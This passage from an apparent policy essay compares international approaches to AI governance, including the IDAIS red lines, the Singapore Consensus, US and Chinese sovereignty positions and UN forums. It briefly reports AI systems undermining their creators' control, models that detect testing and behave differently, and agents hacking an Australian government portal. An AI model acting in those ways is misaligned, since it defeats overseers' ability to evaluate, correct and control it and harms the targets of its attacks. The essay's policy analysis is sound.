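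A group of AI scientists from China and the West first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists 19 signatories. They wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and define red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They also asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They came close to the roadmap's aim in one sentence, which called for advanced AI to be aligned with its designer's intent "as well as appropriate norms and values", but they did not say whose norms those were.

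They wrote the red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
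- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

About two dozen people signed. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, as well as Russell, Zhang, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also signed, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, although ByteDance had stayed away from the Geneva meetings. The Western signatories were academics and non-profit staff, and none were from a leading AI company.

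People from such different political systems could sign partly because the list hardly touches on speech, religion or privacy. But it still involves some value judgments. Whether a system has increased its influence "unduly" depends on how much influence it should have, and officials in Washington and Beijing might well disagree about an AI system that drafts laws or allocates a ministry's budget.

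The signatories wanted strict enforcement. Countries would adopt common requirements, and a country could enter global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the standard. This plan resembles Friedman's zone of trusted AI much more than MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of best practices. So people can agree on a short list of dangers and still disagree sharply about how binding the rules against them should be.

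At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to institutions. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require safety assurances for advanced systems and fund independent research on verification. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed this statement.

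The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. The participants wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release. They also asked for red lines, with compliance that others could check, and an international body to coordinate the standards.

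The fifth and latest IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. This time the signatories focused on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention.

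The 2024 Beijing text said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the London text said that some systems could already execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. It predicted that people with minimal resources would have some state-level attack capabilities within a year, and most of its recommendations were about who gets access to such models and how to defend against them. This shows how quickly a red line based on AI capabilities can go out of date. It does not show that red lines can't work, because the 2024 signatories had no power to enforce theirs.

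The London recommendations also conflict with MacCarthy and Schonander's agenda. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full text, in which the scientists ask governments and developers to test dangerous models before release and delay them where necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They consider this particularly important for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't take such a release back. They also want verified defenders to get early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. But most Chinese models are open to download and Chinese defenders lack access to Mythos, so following this advice would mean discussing two of the subjects that MacCarthy and Schonander exclude. Excluding them may be politically necessary, but it would remove some of the most useful measures against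 the dangers on the list.

### The Singapore Consensus

Some of the same scientists have also worked on a research agenda. In April 2025, Singapore's government organised a conference on AI safety research that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the Consensus drew on more than 100 experts from 11 countries. A second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition of the Consensus in July.

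The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group on the Chinese side. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry also took part, so the meeting was not purely Track II. A small group drafted the document from existing scientific reviews and revised it several times as participants sent comments.

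Bengio and colleagues divide the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release and making society more resilient to failures. They consider three problems especially pressing after the previous year:

- People increasingly misuse AI, especially for cyberattacks and sexual images of real people.
- Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can strip out their safeguards.
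- Some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a good test result may not mean much.

They describe the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and they leave out research on AI policy. Companies and countries compete to make AI more capable, but they often lose little by sharing safety research, just as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety. Everyone suffers if an accident anywhere frightens the public. A research agenda also doesn't require anyone to accept a rule.

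Avoiding policy is also the document's main limitation, because without policy it can't give companies stronger reasons to use safety methods. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that new ones will not help much unless companies have those stronger reasons.

### Which kinds of cooperation are safe between rivals

The claim that rivals lose little by cooperating on safety is not equally true of every topic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose a way to tell the topics apart. They ask whether joint work could do any of the following:

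1. Make AI more capable in general, including in harmful ways. Training a model on human feedback, for example, improves its safety and its performance together.
2. Help the rival's AI more than one's own.
3. Reveal other national secrets. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
4. Give the rival a chance to cause harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

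They apply these questions to four areas of research, and judge verification and protocols to be easier than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Work on verification mostly doesn't make AI more capable. The risks are that inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or that one side plants a flaw that later lets it pretend to comply. Developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find bugs would reduce the risk of planted flaws.

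Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a framework for deciding when a model is too risky to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. Countries do sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues discuss Chinese examples but regard such misuse as the exception.

Infrastructure is harder because it has many uses. Researchers who share a computing cluster for safety work could also use it to build something dangerous, and either side could tamper with it. Evaluations are harder because testers must learn how to draw out a model's full abilities to find the worst it can do. Researchers who told models to "think step by step" got better test results, for instance, and some developers now build the phrase into their products. Joint testing may also give the other country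 privileged access to the models. Bucknall and colleagues still think countries could cooperate on the less sensitive parts of both areas.

These verdicts are expert judgments, and the paper compares only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum and another is Singer, so several have a stake in dialogue. But the distinctions are useful, including for the previous proposal. A jointly written trust adjudicator would count as shared infrastructure, whereas a common interface between separate national adjudicators is closer to a protocol.

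The test also causes a problem for the short list. Bucknall and colleagues find that cooperating on tests for false or biased content is relatively safe, while cooperating on tests of a model's hacking skills is riskier. But governments can agree that cyberattacks are bad, and they can't agree on what counts as false or biased. The dangers that are easiest to put on a shared agenda are therefore some of the hardest to discuss in detail. Singer's limits on sharing are one response. Sheehan suggests moving to broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange looks too risky. In practice, much of the conversation about pathogens and cyberattacks would probably stay fairly general.

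### What a short list leaves out

A landlord's AI agent that sorts tenants by religion crosses none of the Beijing red lines, and neither does a Chinese-made artificial hip that sends an American's walking data abroad. Most people will encounter AI through systems like these, and an agreement limited to catastrophic risks would not cover them.

Some members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have a related complaint about the debate. At a UN event in September 2026, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa said that people had long talked about AI risk as though either everyone was going to die or it didn't really matter, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Many governments also have priorities other than safety. Brookings reported that in consultations before a large international AI session in 2026, governments were the only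 group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Supporters of the short list can fairly answer that national law still covers what the list leaves out, including the landlord and hip cases. Sheehan points out that China already requires companies to register and test models, label AI-generated content and follow strict rules for companion chatbots. But this still leaves no way to deal with systems that cross borders, which is the problem the roadmap was supposed to solve.

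Supporters of a narrow agreement can also argue that it is a start, and that countries can widen it once they have some experience of working together. This is plausible, but an agreement can widen by becoming more binding, taking in more countries or covering more subjects, and a roadmap for laws and norms would need it to cover far more subjects.

MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the US-China exchange growing into a global network of technical officials, but they insist that it stay "rigidly non-regulatory". They think red lines might eventually come up, after a long period of confidence-building. Signatories of a call for global red lines wanted their agreement to become more binding. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggested that countries draft the lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them by 2026,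 and governments eventually negotiate a treaty. Neither plan leads to an agreement about ordinary law.

Cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union did grow during the Cold War. Their scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping to advance arms control agreements. But those agreements covered the same subject as the scientists' work, nuclear weapons.

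IDAIS is a more direct test, because the Beijing signatories promised to "build on this list" at later meetings. They added proposals for emergency planning, verification and access controls, but after five meetings they are still working on severe risks, and the London statement concentrates on fewer of them than the Beijing one did. In October 2026 around 400 scientists, again including Hinton and Bengio, made an even narrower request, for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with both men, did not sign, and has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks.

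The Singapore Consensus is the best example of a list that expanded to cover more of ordinary life. The 2026 edition makes social resilience a separate category and includes priorities for child safety, mental health and AI agents in the economy, alongside weapons and loss of control. A companion report on agents goes further, with ten principles such as human oversight and traceable identity. Bengio and colleagues describe the rules relevant to these principles in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, which is the kind of comparison a roadmap would need.

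Still, people hardly disagree about the new subjects. No government defends sexual images of children or chatbots that encourage suicide. Chinese and American experts have not used the same process to work out what an AI system should do about political speech or state access to personal data, on which their countries' laws conflict. The document is also a list of research topics, so it could grow without any government accepting a new obligation.

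Domestic regulation can expand more easily than an international agreement. Sheehan describes how Chinese regulators first built registration and testing rules to control what AI spread online, then used the same tools for labelling, companion chatbots and agents. They could do this because one government had authority over all of it. Two rival governments would have to agree again at every step, and the next step after cyberattacks and pathogens would involve the subjects that Webster and Hass left out to keep the talks going.

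## The case for leaving AI rules to each country

Some people think each country can write and enforce its own rules for AI, so governments need no common framework for how AI systems behave. The US government now takes this position publicly. On 19 November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, Donald Trump told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI.

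The three arguments for leaving AI rules to each country concern sovereignty, rivalry and censorship. People often mix them together, but someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Sovereignty

The sovereignty argument is that a people's laws are its own. If an international body or a pair of powerful countries decided how AI systems should act, they would take that decision away from the people who have to live with the results. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science and technology office, makes the American case in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He says AI governance should serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local", and he thinks central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN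 Security Council*, he told the Council in September that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

Leaving rules to each country is also practical, because states can already make any AI sold at home comply with their laws. A country that forbids landlords to discriminate by religion can test a tenant-screening agent and ban it if it breaks the rule, without asking China or the United States. If the rule works badly, the legislature can change it the next year, whereas amending an international framework would require many governments to agree. Countries that try different rules can also learn from each other's mistakes. This approach appeals to India as well as the United States. India prefers flexible governance that suits local needs over uniform international rules, according to The Daily Jagran.

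The practical claim is most convincing for large markets. An AI company will redesign a product to keep its American customers, but it might leave a country where it has few customers. Downloadable models are even harder to regulate, because a regulator can punish a local business for using one but has little power over a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country.

The US government also applies the principle unevenly. Letting every people write its own AI law means letting Europeans write a strict one, but Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, complained in Brussels in April 2026 that European regulation was driving American companies away, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In September, American officials urged the G20 countries to avoid new AI rules. Insurance Journal's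 *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) points out that this largely matches what the biggest AI companies want, and nearly all of them are American. Washington also wants other countries to adopt American technology, "standards, and governance models", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This doesn't refute the sovereignty argument, but it suggests that commercial advantage explains a good part of the official enthusiasm for it.

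Washington does not reject all cooperation either. Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but said it was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* records that the United States and China also both signed the non-technical Delhi Declaration at the summit.

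### China's version of sovereignty

China also emphasises sovereignty, but it wants global rules as well. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, asks countries that supply AI to others to respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". Friedman's column proposed a very similar host-country rule two years later. The initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

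In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs extended the doctrine under the name "digital sovereignty". *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) says that each country may choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and that none should "unilaterally impose rules on others". It also rejects "small-circle governance", meaning rules that a few states make for everyone. Read literally, that would rule out Friedman's trading zone with its two founders, although China might be more willing to accept a small circle that included it.

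That same month, Xi (2026) called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He also said AI should not erode the cultures of different countries. *China's vision for global AI governance* goes further, arguing that global governance can't succeed "if every country builds an entirely separate rulebook". The article is on the website of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds the long-running dialogue with Brookings.

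These positions are less contradictory than they look. If global rules require consensus, any government can block one that threatens its political system, so China can support global rules and still control its own. Still, China's texts do not support leaving all AI rules to each country.

The two governments agree more closely about slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported the response of Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, who said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "technological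 barriers and regulatory monopolies". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes both that editorial and Trump's description of AI safety fears as a "hoax". *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Chinese AI experts rejected a slowdown again in December.

### Rivalry

According to the rivalry argument, common rules would hurt the leading country by slowing it down, revealing what it knows or binding it while its rival cheats. This argument does not depend on who has the right to make laws. After Xi's visit in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

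The strength of this argument depends on whether the AI race can be won. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts the Biden and Trump administrations' views. The Biden administration thought a country could lead the race but not necessarily win it, so it made sense to cooperate on shared dangers while trying to stay ahead. The Trump administration thinks one country will win and then dominate. On that view, even a useful agreement is not worth making if it lowers the chance of winning.

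The fullest case against binding agreements comes from a free-market think tank in Washington. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways in which they can backfire:

- A party leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits.
- A party stays and cheats. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history.

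R Street expects an AI treaty to work less well than limits on battleships did, because inspectors could measure a ship's tonnage but have no similar measure of what an AI model can do. It argues that a research programme that kept to the treaty would look the same as one that broke it. Researchers are studying whether inspectors could tell the two apart.

Common rules might also favour one side's companies even if everyone obeyed them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Beijing's regulatory approach makes it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and creates "increasing costs, friction, and political dilemmas" for American companies. Some Chinese commentators fear the reverse. According to Asia Times (2026), Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, thinks Washington is using AI talks to promote global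 rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. They are unlikely to both be right about the same rules, but either suspicion could prevent an agreement.

The rivalry argument is weaker against the roadmap than against a joint pause or a limit on what models can do. R Street's examples are treaties that restricted what a country could build, whereas the roadmap would mainly govern how products behave in the country where people use them. If a Chinese artificial hip broke American privacy law, the United States could stop importing it, and American companies would not have given up any capability in the meantime. The worry about leaked know-how does apply, since engineers who agree on how to check each other's systems have to explain some of how they work.

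### Lending legitimacy to censorship

A framework that requires AI systems to obey local law would also require them to obey censorship laws. The objection is that other countries would endorse those laws by agreeing to the framework. China already censors AI at home and would continue to do so if every country made its own rules, but without that endorsement.

An American company can currently refuse to build a chatbot that avoids subjects the Chinese government has banned, stay out of China, and explain why. Under the roadmap, obeying the host country's law would be part of the definition of trustworthy AI. A chatbot that answered a Chinese user honestly about a banned subject would count as untrustworthy, and Chinese officials could point out that the United States had helped write the definition. Calling this "alignment" would make it worse by presenting obedience to a censor as a safety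 feature.

American officials have had related worries since at least July 2023, when, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Nextgov, the Trump administration complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, writes that on issues like censorship "the two sides will never agree". He would leave such issues out of the talks and have Washington promote American AI abroad.

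The roadmap would also have to specify whose law counts. Taiwan is developing a language model that uses traditional Chinese characters, which the mainland does not use, and draws on its own government's data and the languages of its ethnic minorities. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, despite its statements about respecting other cultures. Beijing and Taiwan could hardly accept the same framework, because they disagree on whether Taiwan's law is the law of a separate society.

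American companies can still be complicit in abuses if each country sets its own rules. Kratsios offers other governments AI that they can adapt to local culture and run under "sovereign policies". He promises that it comes without "embedded political orthodoxies", but a government that controls the system could add its own. The roadmap would formally endorse this arrangement, and an exception for unjust laws would help only if the parties could agree on which laws were unjust.

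### The charge that dialogue is naive

Critics of talks with China mostly write about official ones, although several of their complaints apply to unofficial ones too. R Street favours talking but warns that "productive dialogues can drift into binding constraints". Kratsios similarly told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. R Street also complains that China sent diplomats without technical expertise to the talks under Biden, and that the Trump administration put its Treasury secretary in charge of the American side.

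Kimmel, the former diplomat, lists the reasons China hawks give. Beijing may want to talk in order to stall, or to look like a "responsible power" while giving up very little. It may also use words like "secure and controllable" to mean protecting its own technology and national security from foreigners. A participant in Track II exchanges, writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, was also struck by "how differently the two sides understand 'AI safety'". Kimmel also recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to hack trade secrets to help their own companies. The promise did not last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hack was intended to achieve.

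Kimmel considers these "fair points" but still wants the US and China to hold talks on dangers they both face. He scorns "wide-eyed scenarios" in which a deal with China contains the risks of advanced AI. He asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six people were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

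Thirteen people from one man's professional network are weak evidence. The officials may be too pessimistic after years of failed talks on other subjects, or the private experts may have seen too few agreements fail. Even so, the result is a reason to discount optimism from people who have only attended unofficial meetings. Brookings answers the charge of naivety by saying its dialogue survived because both governments saw a danger of unintended escalation. That is a good defence of talks about military AI, but neither government has shown similar interest in a roadmap for aligning AI with ordinary law.

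### Agents that cross borders and firms that sell everywhere

The main reply to the sovereignty argument is that a country's regulators cannot reach all the AI that affects it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Regulating AI products sold to Australians gives Australia limited protection against an agent run from another country. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes the same point about a pandemic started abroad by an AI-designed pathogen.

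A defender of sovereignty can answer that hacking is already a crime in most countries, and that police forces cooperate across borders without a shared code of ethics. This answer is reasonable for conduct that both countries forbid, but it fails when an agent's action is legal where its owner lives and illegal where the action takes effect, such as collecting personal data about people in a country with strict privacy law. Somebody then has to decide which law the agent should follow.

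China's internet regulator has proposed part of what is needed. Its non-binding July 2026 initiative, which CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* describes, calls for common ways to identify agents and common technical interfaces between them. A shared identification system could strengthen national control, because a country could find out who was responsible for a foreign agent and apply its own law. So although the border problem shows that states cannot manage alone, it does not undermine the claim that each people should write its own rules.

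The other reply is that AI companies already need some method for handling conflicting laws. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. One country may order a company to delete a record that another orders it to keep. Without a public method, company managers will settle such conflicts privately, which a believer in sovereignty should dislike. But companies have coped with conflicting laws for other products, so this is a stronger argument that a common method would be useful than that it is necessary.

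Neither reply weakens the rivalry argument much, since a rival can break a useful rule as easily as a useless one. Friedman points to the trade at stake and calls the hawks in both capitals "the delusional ones". This might persuade someone who expects a long competition, but anyone who expects one country to win outright will probably accept the lost trade.

The censorship argument also still holds. Companies already follow local law, so the roadmap might change little for a user in Shanghai, but the objection was to other governments approving that arrangement. Supporters could exclude political speech and surveillance, but the roadmap would then cover only some of each society's laws, and they would need to agree on which ones.

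## The case for rules written by public bodies open to all countries

If a roadmap covers only some of each society's laws, someone has to choose which ones. Friedman would leave that to two founding governments, and the Geneva negotiator expected private talks to produce the first proposals. Other critics think neither those governments nor the participants in private talks have the right to choose. To give rules for AI conduct a public mandate, they want governments to write them in a forum every country can join and to answer to their people for the result.

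Many of these critics like the idea that AI should respect local rules. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said that trustworthy AI requires "interoperability, not uniformity", according to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the UN's transcript of the second day. Russell Dlamini, the prime minister of Eswatini, wanted AI to respect "different normative traditions", according to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the first day. A supporter of the roadmap could agree with both of them, and would disagree with the critics mostly about who writes it.

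### Whose laws, and who chooses the drafters

One argument for including every country is that drafters from different countries know different legal systems. A common method can favour some legal systems even if every country supplies its own rules. Mundie's trust adjudicator, for example, checks written law first and uses a community's shared beliefs only where no written law applies. That order suits the United States and China. But courts in Eswatini also enforce Swazi customary law, much of it unwritten, so the adjudicator would consider a binding custom about who may use family land only if no written law applied. A drafter from Eswatini would probably have noticed this problem early.

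Leaders of developing countries usually make the argument in terms of power. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that AI must not become a tool of manipulation for millionaires, as D'Auria reported in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. In a note circulated before the summit and quoted by the South China Morning Post, Brazil had called for governance in which "all nations – not just big corporations" have a voice. The BRICS leaders, including India's, then agreed that the UN system should anchor AI governance to make it inclusive and legitimate, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*.

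Uruguay made a similar case in Geneva on behalf of China and the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. It said AI governance can't succeed if only those with the greatest technological capabilities shape it. China is one of the two countries with the greatest capabilities and a likely founder of a private roadmap, but the statement let it side with the countries such a roadmap would leave out.

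The second part of the argument is that the convener of a Track II dialogue decides whom to invite. A Brazilian or Indian who disliked the choice of participants at the Shaikh Group's meetings had nobody to complain to. Governments also sometimes represent their people badly, but voters in a democracy can replace them.

Privacy helps participants in these talks speak candidly, but it also makes them hard to hold to account. Suppose a private roadmap required AI agents to follow the law where the user is, even when they collect data about people elsewhere. That rule would benefit countries with many AI companies and users and hurt countries whose citizens' data foreign agents collect. Under the Chatham House Rule, people in the latter countries could not find out who proposed it, and they would hear about any objections only if a participant chose to report them. This matters little while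 participants are only exploring ideas, but much more once governments start copying from their draft.

Speakers from Brazil, India and other developing countries had a related complaint at a February 2026 meeting that Tewari and Hickok (2026) describe in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*. They rejected the assumption that other countries can simply adopt safety frameworks from the Global North. Many participants thought AI safety was first about harms that are already happening, such as discriminatory systems, and worried that focusing on extreme future risks would draw attention away from them. One speaker described "a tyranny of small differences", in which everyone supports preventing harm but nobody can agree which harms come first. Tewari and Hickok do not name the speakers.

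Many countries would need more than formal membership. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, including some advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. In the United Nations transcript, the Maldives' technology minister, speaking for a nation of about half a million people, asked for "local capability rather than permanent dependency".

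This is a problem for the version of the roadmap in which each country builds its own adjudicator. Hafid's rule was "capacity before compliance", and the Maldives would probably have to rent an adjudicator from an American or Chinese company, which would interpret Maldivian law on its behalf. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns of this kind of dependence on foreign systems, including ones trained on a country's own data.

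### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel together, by consensus, in August 2025. The Dialogue is open to all 193 member states. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries at the Geneva meeting, although Brookings describes all 193 as sitting at the same table. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser even though it rejects global rules.

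The Dialogue cannot write rules. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, call it a "non-negotiating format" in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one in which governments and others exchange practices and discuss the panel's evidence. They warned before the meeting that it must not shrink to two days of scripted national statements. Some of it was like that, with most governments given three minutes each and a microphone that switched off automatically when time ran out. There were also thematic discussions and many side events.

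Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and one of the Geneva meeting's two co-chairs, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online. The 1945 San Francisco conference produced a treaty, the UN Charter, after two months of negotiation, while the Geneva meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs. Several participants in a Brookings discussion that July saw the meeting as the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. They noted that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

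A forum open to all countries may still be closed to the public. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1* describes a closed meeting whose organisers had reviewed the delegates beforehand. Five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that too few women and Indigenous people had a voice and that governments rarely engaged directly with non-government participants. They asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas and to tell people clearly when they were on the speakers' list. UN membership also leaves out some societies with their own laws, such as Taiwan. Even so, anyone can read what Eswatini's prime minister asked for in Geneva, which is not possible for the 2023 meetings that the Shaikh Group convened there.

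The scientific panel's 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms. Its preliminary report came out just before the Dialogue. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel found that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but people rarely test whether they work.

Its findings on language matter for any plan that covers norms, because a system that handles a language badly will have trouble learning the norms of the people who speak it. Anna Korhonen, who presented that part of the report, told the Dialogue that current AI serves only a handful of the world's 7,000 or so languages, though at least 1,000 more already have the foundations AI would need. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue discusses that evidence,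 but neither body drafts rules.

### A European treaty and a Chinese organisation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. Its members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Uruguay, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign.

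Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and provide a way to seek a remedy when an AI system violates someone's rights. Each party may apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them in some other way. National security is exempt. Signatories are bound only if they ratify the treaty, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council.

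Under the convention, unlike the roadmap, a country's own law does not settle what its AI systems may do, because that law must also respect human rights. This largely answers the objection that an international framework would endorse censorship, but it makes the convention hard for China to accept. The drafting was also not very representative, since China, India, Brazil and all African countries were absent from the negotiations. The Global Network Initiative nevertheless recommended that governments worldwide converge on shared human rights frameworks such as this one.

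China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by the time of the Brookings discussion. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries build their own AI. Speakers at Brookings thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that no Western and few African countries had signed. They also thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The organization's members are governments, but with 29 founders and one of the two AI powers as host, it does not yet have a much better claim to represent the world than a private dialogue does.

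### A roadmap anchored in the UN

Camelli and de Mooij also want a roadmap, but one that governments would negotiate through the UN. It would be a single framework document with six annexes:

- A common framework for testing the most advanced models.
- A declaration on AI and information, covering elections, authentic content and the duties of platforms.
- A plan for sharing access to computing power, data and skills.
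- Minimum standards for governments' own use of AI.
- A mechanism for making national rules compatible.
- A paper on which UN institutions should coordinate the work.

The mechanism for compatible rules comes closest to the Geneva negotiator's idea. It would set minimum requirements for what developers document and disclose, and provide templates for one country to recognise another's checks. For instance, the developer of a tenant-screening agent might write one set of documents on its tests that regulators in India and Brazil would both accept, though each would still apply its own discrimination law. This would help regulators work together, but it would not specify how the agent should behave.

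There is demand for shared international rules outside the rich countries. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the Dialogue that African companies struggle to expand abroad "when every market has a different rulebook". Differing local rules are costly, especially for firms in small markets.

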